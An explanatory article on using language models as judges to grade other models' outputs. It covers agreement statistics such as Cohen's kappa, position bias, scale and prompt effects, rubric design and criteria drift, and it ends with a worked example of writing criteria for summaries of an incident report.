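# Grading AI Outputs with AI Judges: Explicit Rubrics, Audit Trails and Human Checks

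## How a language model grades another model's output

A model judge, or LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model prompted to grade another model's output, such as a summary, a piece of advice, a report or a reply in a conversation. The judge returns a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two candidates. Developers use judges to compare systems, to produce feedback for training new ones, and to label data. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) examine one example of each use and argue that adoption has outpaced the evidence that the judges work.

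### Why developers hand the grading to a model

A program can grade some outputs without a judge, by marking a multiple-choice answer or comparing a number with an answer key. A news summary has no key, because two good summaries of the same article may share few words. The older method was to have a person write a reference text, then count the words or phrases it shared with the output. BLEU and ROUGE, the standard metrics of this kind, do badly on open-ended writing. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared several metrics with human ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation on which 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. The simplest form of ROUGE averaged 0.19 across four qualities of the summaries. GPT-4, prompted as a judge, averaged 0.51, which is far better but still leaves considerable disagreement with people.

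People can grade AI outputs themselves, but it takes a long time. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals grade AI-made spreadsheets, slide decks, legal and financial documents, and other work products from 44 occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For each model, they collected three outputs on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each output. That comes to 1,980 comparisons, or roughly a working year for one person, which is too long to repeat for every new version of a system. They therefore also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They offer it as a cheaper proxy but still recommend the human experts.

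### One judge call

*G-Eval* shows the parts of a judge call clearly because it grades one quality of one text at a time. The prompt first gives the task, which is to rate a summary of a news article on one metric. It then gives the criterion, meaning one stated requirement or quality on which the judge grades the output. Here the criterion is coherence, scored from 1 to 5, and a short definition says that a summary should build from sentence to sentence rather than just pile up related information. The evaluation steps come next (identify the article's main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, assign a score). Liu and colleagues had the language model write these steps itself. The prompt ends with the article and the summary, and the judge fills in a score, which is its verdict, or final decision.

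The raw number turned out to be rather blunt. Judges tended to give one score, often a 3, to most outputs, and they returned whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals. Liu and colleagues therefore weighted each possible score $s_i$ by the probability $p(s_i)$ that the model assigned to it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

If the model puts probability 0.1 on a 2, 0.6 on a 3 and 0.3 on a 4, the final score is 3.2. GPT-4 did not expose these probabilities at the time, so G-Eval estimated them by running the same prompt 20 times. The decimals allow finer rankings but don't clarify the scale. The prompt defines coherence in general, and its steps add only that 1 is the lowest score and 5 the highest, so the judge has to decide what separates a 2 from a 3.

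Many judge calls also request a rationale, a written explanation of the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tell the judge to write a short explanation and then give its verdict in double square brackets, so that a program can find it. In one of their tests, however, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each broke the format in up to 3.8% of cases.

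In the general form that Chehbouni and colleagues take from an earlier survey, a judge receives the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to grade and, optionally, a reference. It can return a result, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The criteria vary most in practice, and can range from several pages of text to the single question of which answer is better.

### One output or two, with or without a reference

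A judge can score a single output, or it can compare two outputs and pick the better one or declare a tie. Comparison is often easier because it doesn't require a fixed standard for what counts as a 7 out of 10. But the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems. Comparing every pair takes 15 match-ups per question for 6 systems and 1,225 for 50. The order of the two answers can also affect the verdict, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the answers swapped and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. Scoring outputs individually takes only one call per output, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift if the judge model changes.

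Zheng and colleagues compared the two formats by converting GPT-4's single scores into comparisons and checking them against its direct comparisons of the same answers. The formats agreed in 97% of cases when both named a winner, and in 70% when ties were included. Most disagreements were therefore about whether a pair was a tie.

A reference answer changes the judge's job more. Zheng and colleagues describe a word problem about a bookshop bill whose correct total is 280 dollars. GPT-4 reached 280 when it solved the problem alone. As a judge, faced with one answer of 115 and another of 295, it listed the right subtotals of 100, 90 and 90, but added them up to 295 and declared the second answer correct. On ten mathematics questions, each with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem first, within the same prompt, reduced this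 to 6. When GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call and was then shown its solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3. The reference contained no human knowledge, but it helped because GPT-4 had produced it without seeing the wrong answers. Twenty cases are few, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger at mathematics, but the example shows that a judge can misgrade a task it is able to do.

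Open-ended tasks can have many good answers, so some evaluators treat the reference answer as a competitor to the AI system's output. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, does this with GDPval tasks. The judge receives the task, a rubric, the source evidence and two work products, one from an AI system and one from a human expert, without being told which is which. A win or a tie counts as success for the AI system. In a consistency check, three small models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini) served as judges, using the same rubric and evidence. Any two of them gave the same verdict in 72.3% to 77.2% of cases, so switching from one judge to another changed about a quarter of the verdicts.

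### Holistic scores and rubrics

A rubric is a written set of criteria with a description of what earns each score. The word comes from education, where teachers have long used rubrics to grade essays and projects, so that different teachers grade alike and students know what to aim at. Model judges use the same kind of rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, adopts three levels of detail from educational assessment. A summary of a court ruling can illustrate them.

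At the holistic level, the judge gives the summary one overall grade, say 7 out of 10. Zheng and colleagues wrote a single-answer prompt of this kind. The judge considers six factors (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and gives one number from 1 to 10, but the prompt doesn't specify how much each factor counts. A 7 could mean that the summary is accurate but thin, or that it is detailed but gets the date of the ruling wrong. Zheng and colleagues list combining these qualities into one score as a limitation of their study.

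An analytic rubric scores each quality separately. *G-Eval* gave news summaries separate scores for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, so a reader could see when a weak summary was fluent but inconsistent with its source. Atomic rubrics break the standard into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the summary state which party won?" and "Does it name the court?" Chen and colleagues say the judge then answers "whether" instead of "how much". They regard the holistic form more as a precursor of rubric-based grading than as a full rubric.

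Breaking a rubric into yes-or-no questions works better for facts and explicit instructions, where someone can verify each answer, than for style. Whether a summary is well organised is a matter of degree, even when the form allows only yes or no. A long list of easy questions may also leave out the one quality that mattered, and someone still has to combine the separate answers into a verdict.

### Consistent and wrong

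A grade can lack reliability or validity, two terms from measurement theory, which social scientists developed for quantities that nobody can observe directly. Reliability is how consistently repeated or equivalent gradings give the same result, and validity is how well a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

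Suppose a judge always picks the first answer it is shown, and we test it on 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, with the order within each pair chosen at random. If we repeat the test with the answers in the same order, the judge will give the same 100 verdicts. It is perfectly reliable, but it picks the right answer only about half the time.

Real judges can give repeatable verdicts and still favor an answer because of its position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models and showed each one pairs of answers in both orders, so that a judge with no position preference would choose the first answer half the time. Two widely deployed models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a repeat reliability of at least 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a check of repeatability alone would have passed both. Yet their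 choices departed from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively. The researchers ran every model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so part of the repeatability came from that setting.

Swapping the order of the answers exposes position bias, but other systematic errors are harder to detect. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score summaries written by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher average scores, even in the group where human annotators had preferred the writers' versions. Repeating the test would not reveal this error, and there was no order to swap because GPT-4 scored each summary separately. Validity is also hard to establish here because the human annotators agreed with each other barely more than expected by chance. When a judge disagrees with such annotators, the cause may be bias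 in the judge or a poor human standard.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The usual test of a judge is to compare its verdicts with those of people. Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the two give the same verdict. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate, because two graders who both pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whether or not they notice the same faults. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

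$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

Take 200 outputs. The judge and a human each pass 80% of them, and they agree on 85%.

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
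|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Judge fails | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

If the two graded independently, both would pass an output with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, which is a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The table shows that the judge passed 15 of the 40 outputs that the human failed. If the purpose of grading is to catch bad outputs, that matters far more than the 85% raw agreement. A judge that passed everything would reach 80% raw agreement here, with a kappa of 0.

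Kappa is hard to interpret without the pass rates because it depends on how common each verdict is. If both graders had passed half the outputs, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Labels such as "moderate" for values around 0.5 are conventions with little justification. For scores on an ordered scale, quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5.

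The early case for model judges rested on raw agreement. *G-Eval* appeared in March 2023 and the study by Zheng and colleagues in June, both with GPT-4 as the main judge. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, their test of conversational ability. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties, which removes over a third of the votes that compared GPT-4 with a human. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, where random verdicts would agree 33% of the time. Both sets of figures supported the claim that GPT-4 matched the voters about as well as they matched one another, and the practice spread quickly. Larger studies have since found that raw agreement was well above kappa, which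 corrects for chance agreement, in every judge they tested.

All these figures describe a judge's behaviour over many outputs. Someone whose report has just received a 2 out of 5 can't use a kappa of 0.53 to work out whether that grade is a mistake. Running the judge again won't settle it either, since the judge may repeat the same mistake. To check the grade, she would need to know what the judge was grading for, why the report lost marks, and how the judge got from those lost marks to a 2.

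## What a judge does when the criteria are left to it

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit. One answer is correct but curt. Another is friendly and explains what to do next, but gets a deadline wrong. If the judge is given only the question "Which answer is better?", its choice determines whether the wrong deadline counts for more than the missing advice.

A single verdict doesn't reveal a judge's standard, so researchers can keep the answers fixed and change something else, such as the wording of the prompt, the numbers on the scale or the judge model. Since the answers are the same, any change in the verdicts comes from the grading. Some of that change will be noise, because many judges give different verdicts even on identical reruns.

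### One overall score and no reference

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied the holistic scores that judges give single responses without a reference answer. It used 5,000 prompts from a public dataset that includes a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt. Twelve judge models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, scored each response ten times on a scale of 1 to 5 and ten times on one of 1 to 10. All twelve are older and weaker than the best judges of late 2026.

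The researchers then measured how often a judge's score for a response matched the score it gave that response most often. The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, matched 70% to 80% of the time. Llama 8B and Prometheus-v2 7B, a model trained specifically for judging, matched 40% to 50% of the time. The temperature was 0.7, so a lower setting or an average over several runs would remove some of this variation.

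The scores also bunched near the top of the scale, which averaging doesn't fix. On the 10-point scale, the preferred responses often scored above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues think most responses look good when a judge sees them on their own. The bunching produced many ties. On the 5-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave both responses the same score in 42.5% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 69%.

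A longer scale broke many of these ties, but sometimes in favor of the response that GPT-4, which supplied the preferences, had rejected. When InternLM2.5 used a ten-point scale instead of a five-point one, its ties fell to about 34% of pairs, but the share in which it scored the rejected response higher rose from 14% to 32%. The longer scale let the judge give different scores to more pairs without adding criteria for choosing between the responses.

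Girrbach and colleagues got better results by using the model's internal probabilities. They either weighted each possible score by its probability, as *G-Eval* did, or asked whether the response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. These methods made the scores repeatable and raised average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points, but the resulting decimal scores don't make the scale any clearer.

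### Changing the scale, the prompt or the model

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten much more recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. In one task, the judges rated about 500 short sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. Between 10 and 15 people had already rated each sentence from 1 to 7. The researchers combined the ten models with four rating scales and three increasingly detailed prompts, then converted every score to the 1-to-7 range. They measured each judge's "bias", which they defined as how far its average score was above or below the human average.

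Changing the scale alone shifted bias by up to 0.93 points, about a sixth of the range. This largest shift was in the toxicity ratings, where most of the problem came from a scale that ran from −3 to 3. On that scale, judges rated the sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did. The likely reason is that 0 looks like a neutral score, but a judge that gives a harmless sentence a 0 has placed it halfway up the toxicity scale. Prompts that described what each score meant reduced the problem. Among the other three scales, the choice of scale moved toxicity ratings by only 0.07 points on average.

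In the other task, the judges marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer provided. They were 96.5% accurate on average, and no combination of model and prompt fell below 92.7%, but the kind of mistake they made varied with the prompt and the model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it marks a wrong answer as correct. Leniency fell from 81.3% under the shortest prompt to 52.4% under the most detailed one, a drop of 28.9 percentage points. Switching the model changed it by up to 56.1 points.

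The counts behind these percentages are small. A judge that is 96.5% accurate makes about 21 mistakes in 600 answers. With the shortest prompt, roughly 17 of those would be wrong answers that it passed, and with the longest prompt, roughly 11. The longest prompt also changed what "correct" meant, because it required the judge to check the reasoning behind a matching answer and to fail an answer with several parts if any part was missing. Those instructions probably caused some of the added strictness. With a short prompt, the judge decides for itself whether to apply such rules.

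Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the judges "broadly trustworthy in aggregate". Design choices rarely changed accuracy, and on the rating task the average judge differed from the human average by only 0.11 points. They recommend short prompts and cheaper models, provided that evaluators pool the results of two or three models and check the direction of the errors.

This is good evidence against the idea that every detail of a judge's set-up matters. But the tasks left the judges little to decide, since one task had an answer key and people largely agree about the sentiment of a short sentence. The accuracy figure also depends partly on the judges' verdicts. For 553 of the 600 answers, at least 90% of the set-ups agreed, and the researchers used that shared verdict as the correct label. A mistake that nearly all the judges made would therefore count as correct. The researchers resolved the other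 47 by hand. On those, two set-ups that differed only in the judge model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Grading a report or a piece of advice is probably more like grading these 47 answers than the rest.

### Similar totals, different winners

Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to difficult prompts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) kept the answers fixed and changed the judge's instructions. GPT-4.1 compared GPT-4.1 mini's and o3-mini's answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, judging each pair in both orders. Under Arena-Hard's default instructions, the judge first writes its own answer, then considers helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity, errors and missing information. Yorke's alternative instructions put factual and technical accuracy first, even when the less accurate answer was more helpful.

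Rerunning the default set-up changed the outcome (a win for one model, a win for the other, or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. Yorke therefore compared how often each change of instructions changed the outcome with the average rerun rate of the two set-ups involved. Switching to the accuracy-first criteria changed 26.9% of outcomes, while rerunning the two set-ups changed 20.2% on average, so the change of criteria accounts for 6.7 percentage points.

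| Change to the default set-up | Change in overall score (0–100) | Outcomes changed | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy comes first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Prompt adds a description of the task as coding help | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Judge returns only a verdict, without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

The accuracy-first criteria moved the overall score by only half a point, which could be due to chance. They still changed the outcome on dozens of prompts, which the total doesn't show. The verdict-only set-up did move the total, mostly because ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. It also dropped several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

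In an earlier round of tests, Yorke also replaced the judge, GPT-4.1, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The overall score changed by only 0.18 points, but the outcome changed on 38.3% of the prompts, 19 percentage points more than in a repeat of the default set-up.

Yorke deliberately chose two models with nearly equal scores, which left many close calls, and the changes were concentrated in those. A pair with a clear gap in scores would probably show fewer changes. The study also has almost no independent labels, so we can't tell from it whether the accuracy-first judge was more accurate.

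### Criteria that shift between comparisons

A judge might also change its standard from one comparison to the next, even with the same prompt. For the tenant's question, it could compare answers A and B on accuracy but B and C on tone. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, call this situational preference. Such preferences can be circular, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

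The SAGE test measures a judge's inconsistency without using human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. Local inconsistency is the share of pairs for which the two orders give conflicting verdicts. Global inconsistency is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking, with ties allowed.

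Feng and colleagues tested 13 judges. On an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro was locally inconsistent on 7.2% of pairs. On a hard set, with all six answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was inconsistent on 25%. GPT-5-Chat's rate rose from 14.3% on the easy set to 43.6% on the hard one. According to the paper's abstract, both models were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the detailed results support that only for Gemini.

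The researchers then had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. Local inconsistency fell by 16.1% and global inconsistency by 11%. They take this as evidence of "extreme situational preferences", but the effect looks more modest. A 16.1% cut would take a judge from 25 inconsistent pairs in 100 to about 21, so most of the inconsistency remains with a fixed rubric.

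The global figures also support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25% on the hard set comes to 3.75 inconsistent pairs per question, each of which requires at least one changed verdict. Its global inconsistency was 4.08, so nearly all of it could come from conflicts between the two orders of the same pair, where the judge saw the same two answers both times. Shifting criteria may well be part of the problem, but position effects and randomness would produce much of the same pattern.

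Another limit of a rubric written by the judge is that it is still the judge's own standard. It helps that the rubric stays the same across comparisons and that a person can read it. But it could rank a friendly tone above a correct deadline, and the judge would then make that choice more consistently.

A judge's preference can also depend on whether it scores answers separately or compares them directly. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5-Chat do both with the same answers, and the results matched 77.7% of the time on the easy set and 41.5% on the hard one. People had trouble with the hard set too. Twenty graduate students gave conflicting results on 33.2% of the pairs in a sample, a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the full set but lower than GPT-5-Chat's. However, different students saw the two orders of each pair, so their rate includes disagreement between people, while a judge's rate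 reflects inconsistency within a single model.

### Contested words

Sometimes a prompt names a standard, but the word it uses has several defensible meanings. A manager might ask a model which applicant is most qualified, and "qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or teamwork. If the model returns only a name, the manager may take it as a fact about the applicants and not realize that the model also chose what "qualified" meant.

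In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) coined the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model settles on one reading of a word that has more than one legitimate reading, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally work out or dispute the meaning. They call it "normative smuggling" when the result also looks neutral, so that the model's values quietly replace the user's.

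Defining "harmful" in a rubric helps only up to a point. The word is ambiguous. It can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and the rubric can say which of these it covers. But emotional harm is still vague, since there is no sharp line at which a remark becomes harmful enough to count. The judge has to draw that line in each borderline case, even when several ratings would be reasonable.

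People settle the meanings of words all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to do so to be useful. They object when nobody can see or challenge the choice. A model's verdict may lack the safeguards common in courts, which usually give reasons for their interpretation of a contested word and name the judge, and often let the losing side appeal.

Adding more model judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a panel of judge models applied Anthropic's written principles for its AI systems and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counted as humanity's benefit. They argue that unanimous verdicts could be more troubling, because they would suggest that the phrase has only one correct reading. Their paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often ambiguity collapse does harm.

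A detailed rubric can leave contested words in place. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic phrased from five political positions. The judge, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias in an answer:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
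- covering one side where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist"
- refusing a political question without "a valid justification under the Model Spec", OpenAI's document on how its models should behave

This rubric is far more specific than asking whether an answer is objective, but someone still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate and which justifications are valid. For example, one of the test questions is "What are the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico?" The rubric allows one-sided coverage if the user requested it, but the published wording leaves open whether asking about costs counts as such a request. If it does, an answer that lists only costs is fine; otherwise, that answer shows bias because it leaves out the benefits.

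OpenAI published only a simplified version of the judge's instructions, so the full version may settle cases like this one. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate what it means by objectivity and used them to check the judge's scores. That ties the judge to OpenAI's understanding of objectivity, though even the reference answers didn't score zero for bias. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models score about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. A reader who disagrees with OpenAI about which viewpoints are legitimate can't assume that bias as she understands it has fallen by the same amount.

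Two judges can also read the same contested word differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares GPT-5 with the company's usual judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a sample of 250 prompts. Both graded whether a model was even-handed towards opposing political requests, and their results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic looked into the discrepancy and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply merely acknowledged that the issue was complex, without doing what the user asked. It also passed some pairs in which both sides got help but one side got the better argument. Claude failed both kinds of pair, so it seems to have taken even-handedness to require replies of similar substance and quality, a stricter standard than GPT-5's. Anthropic notes that it couldn't match the two judges' confidence thresholds exactly, which may explain part of the gap.

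### When "which is better?" is enough

Comparing answers without criteria makes sense when the aim is to find out what users prefer. A user may like an answer for its tone, or for a reason no rubric author would have thought of, and a rubric would replace the user's standard with its author's. But this is mainly a reason to ask users. A model judge without criteria gives its own preference, which can stand in for users' preferences only to the extent that someone has compared the two, as Zheng and colleagues did with human votes.

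Bare comparisons are also safer when only the total matters. Between the first two identical runs in Yorke's experiment, 105 prompts changed outcome, but 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out. Yorke concludes that a set-up can be reliable enough to rank two models but not to label individual prompts. It also helps if the outputs differ a lot in quality, since the judges in SAGE were far more consistent on the easy set. However, only changes that run in both directions cancel out. If a judge consistently favours friendly answers, a larger sample will measure that bias more precisely but won't remove it.

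A developer may also start with comparisons without set criteria because she doesn't yet know what separates good outputs from bad ones. When two judges disagree on a pair, she can read both answers and work out what each judge might have rewarded. In the tenant's case, she would soon find the wrong deadline and could then decide how much it should count before a judge grades the next answer.

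## Turning an unstated standard into observable criteria

The developer who spots the wrong deadline in the tenant's answer discovers part of her standard by reading outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people do this and described how people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. So she probably can't finish her rubric before she starts grading.

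The goal is a set of observable criteria. A criterion is observable if two readers can decide it by pointing to something in the output or in a named source. "Gives the deadline stated on the government's tenancy page" is observable, unlike "gives useful advice", because both readers can open the page and compare it with the output.

### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool that helps a developer write automatic checks for the outputs of one prompt. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests yes-or-no criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, as a short program or as a prompt for a model judge. Meanwhile, the developer gives outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches her grades. At the end she sees how many of the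 bad outputs the checks caught and how many good ones they wrongly failed.

The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses its criteria without human help. On 100 product descriptions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Each set also failed 39% of the good outputs, so neither was ready for use. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, including one against negative remarks about the product. SPADE checked for such remarks with a program that searched for phrases such as "disappointed". On a second task, with 84 outputs based on doctor–patient calls, each tool caught only a third of the bad outputs, though EvalGen needed fewer checks.

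All nine participants in the main study had experience building products on language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, and the participants had up to 40 minutes to produce checks for its answers. Only two chose to grade some outputs before settling on criteria. One of the others later said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

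Five of the nine participants changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They added criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants wanted the model to pick out only proper nouns. At first they rejected any answer that contained a common noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant hadn't thought about hashtags until some answers copied them from the tweet and others turned "#Nike" into "Nike".

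Drift also makes the early grades unreliable. One participant twice gave a thumbs down to an answer that seemed fine, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. EvalGen then used those grades to choose its checks.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging outputs, and they doubt that more time would settle them. They point out that courts keep refining their standards as new cases arrive, and that teachers revise rubrics as they mark. The comparison is reasonable, but a 40-minute session can't show how long criteria keep drifting. The participants were also new to the task, which probably made drift more likely. Someone who has edited incident reports for ten years should need to revise their criteria for them less often.

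*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger log of revisions, made by 15 practitioners at IBM as they refined their criteria over 131 evaluations. The judges were older open models such as Llama 3 70B. When the participants graded outputs one at a time, their most common change was to make a definition more specific (37%), followed by switching to another judge model (18%). Switching models can raise agreement with the judge without making the standard any clearer.

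In one task, participants had to grade an office party invitation for inclusiveness. Some required it to name the holidays of several cultures, while others wanted no mention of culture at all. Another was concerned with affordability and required any gift exchange to stay within $40. A second reader could check each of these rules, but an invitation that passes one could fail another. Writing the criterion down shows colleagues which meaning of inclusiveness the grader chose, and they may well object to it.

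### Learning or fitting

A criterion that someone adds after reading outputs may reflect something she has learned about the task, or it may do little more than describe the outputs she happened to see. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compare the second possibility to overfitting in machine learning, where a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data.

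In one study, five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users wrote criteria for answers to questions about nutrition or algebra. The lay users had all used a dietitian, tutor or similar service. Each person drafted a list after reading only the request, then added to or revised it after reading three AI-written answers. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went through the same two stages.

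Some of the later criteria look like learning. When an answer about weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should include neither. She had professional grounds for that rule, and the answer only reminded her of it. By contrast, after an answer gave multiplying both sides by 4 as the next step in an equation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a criterion requiring the response to identify that step. This criterion would fail a good hint that used a different method.

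The counts are harder to interpret. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before seeing any answers, but wrote an average of 4.2 each afterwards. Criteria that called for follow-up questions fell from 2.6 per dietitian to 0.6. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete answers may have narrowed people's attention. But the later counts cover only criteria added or changed at that stage, and a dietitian who had already asked for follow-up questions had no need to do so again.

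No one in the study applied the criteria to new answers, so the results can't show whether participants were learning what to look for or fitting the criteria to the answers they had read. A developer can ask whether she has a reason for a criterion that doesn't depend on the outputs she read. She can then check whether applying it to new outputs, preferably from another model, gives the grades she would give.

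Whether it is right to relax the proper-noun rule depends on the reason. If the list of names will only help people search the tweets, an occasional common noun may do no harm, and the rule was too strict. But if the only reason is that GPT-3.5 Turbo kept breaking the rule, relaxing it hides a fault in the model. This is especially risky when developers use the rubric to compare models, because criteria fitted to one model's habits can favor that model.

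### From grades to a first rubric

The two studies seem to give opposite advice. Shankar and colleagues want people to grade and refine criteria together, while Szymanski and colleagues want experts to write criteria before any output can influence them. A developer can do both by writing a short list from the task alone, keeping a copy, and then starting to grade. The copy will later show her which criteria came from the outputs. The rest of the work has six steps:

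1. **Grade a varied sample.** It should include unusual inputs, outputs from more than one model, and some outputs that are likely to be bad. A fault that never appears in the sample is unlikely to suggest a criterion. Neither study tested how many outputs are enough.
2. **Write down the reason for each grade**, with the passage that prompted it. A thumbs down on its own doesn't identify the fault, and three of the EvalGen participants had trouble keeping all their criteria in mind while giving a single grade.
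3. **Turn the reasons into criteria.** Several reasons may describe the same fault. Each criterion needs a wording that a second reader could apply without asking what the author meant.
4. **Test the criteria on fresh outputs.** Two people grade them separately, using only the written text. If they disagree, the wording is probably unclear. If they agree on a result that neither of them wants, the criterion itself is wrong.
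5. **Freeze a version**, with a number and a date, and regrade the earlier outputs with it. Otherwise the first and last grades follow different standards.
6. **Record later changes**, including the old wording, the output that prompted the change, and the reason for it.

The fourth step is easy to skip. In the EvalAssist study, participants stopped when they felt satisfied with their criteria. They had tuned those criteria on a handful of outputs, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the criteria would work on the next hundred.

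### An illustrative case: summarising an incident report

Suppose a company has a model summarise its incident reports for managers, and the only instruction to the judge is to look for "a good summary of an incident report". The company and the following report are invented:

> On 3 March, an expired security certificate stopped card payments on our website for 47 minutes, and 1,240 customers could not pay. Engineers installed a new certificate. They will set up automatic renewal by 14 March.

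An operations manager grades a first batch of summaries and notes her reasons. One summary blames "a technical fault". Another leaves out the number of customers. A third adds that no card details leaked, which may be true but isn't in the report. One stops at the repair and never mentions automatic renewal, and one runs to 190 words, longer than the report itself. From these notes she writes five criteria. The summary:

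- states the reported cause
- gives the number of customers affected
- adds no claim absent from the report
- names the next action
- has at most 80 words

Her first wordings of two of these were much vaguer:

| Vague wording | How two readers could differ | Repaired wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Explains the cause clearly" | One accepts "a technical fault"; the other wants the expired certificate | States the cause as specifically as the report does. If the report gives no cause, the summary says that the cause is unknown. |
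| "Is faithful to the report" | One fails only contradictions; the other also fails additions | Every claim in the summary appears in the report or follows from its figures. A single claim that does neither fails the summary, even if the claim is true. |

She then tries the criteria on ten new reports. In one, the team is still counting the affected customers, so an accurate summary can't give a number and fails the second criterion. She revises the criterion to also accept a summary that says the number isn't known yet. This is drift, but she can defend it without mentioning any summary, because a manager needs to know that the count is unfinished.

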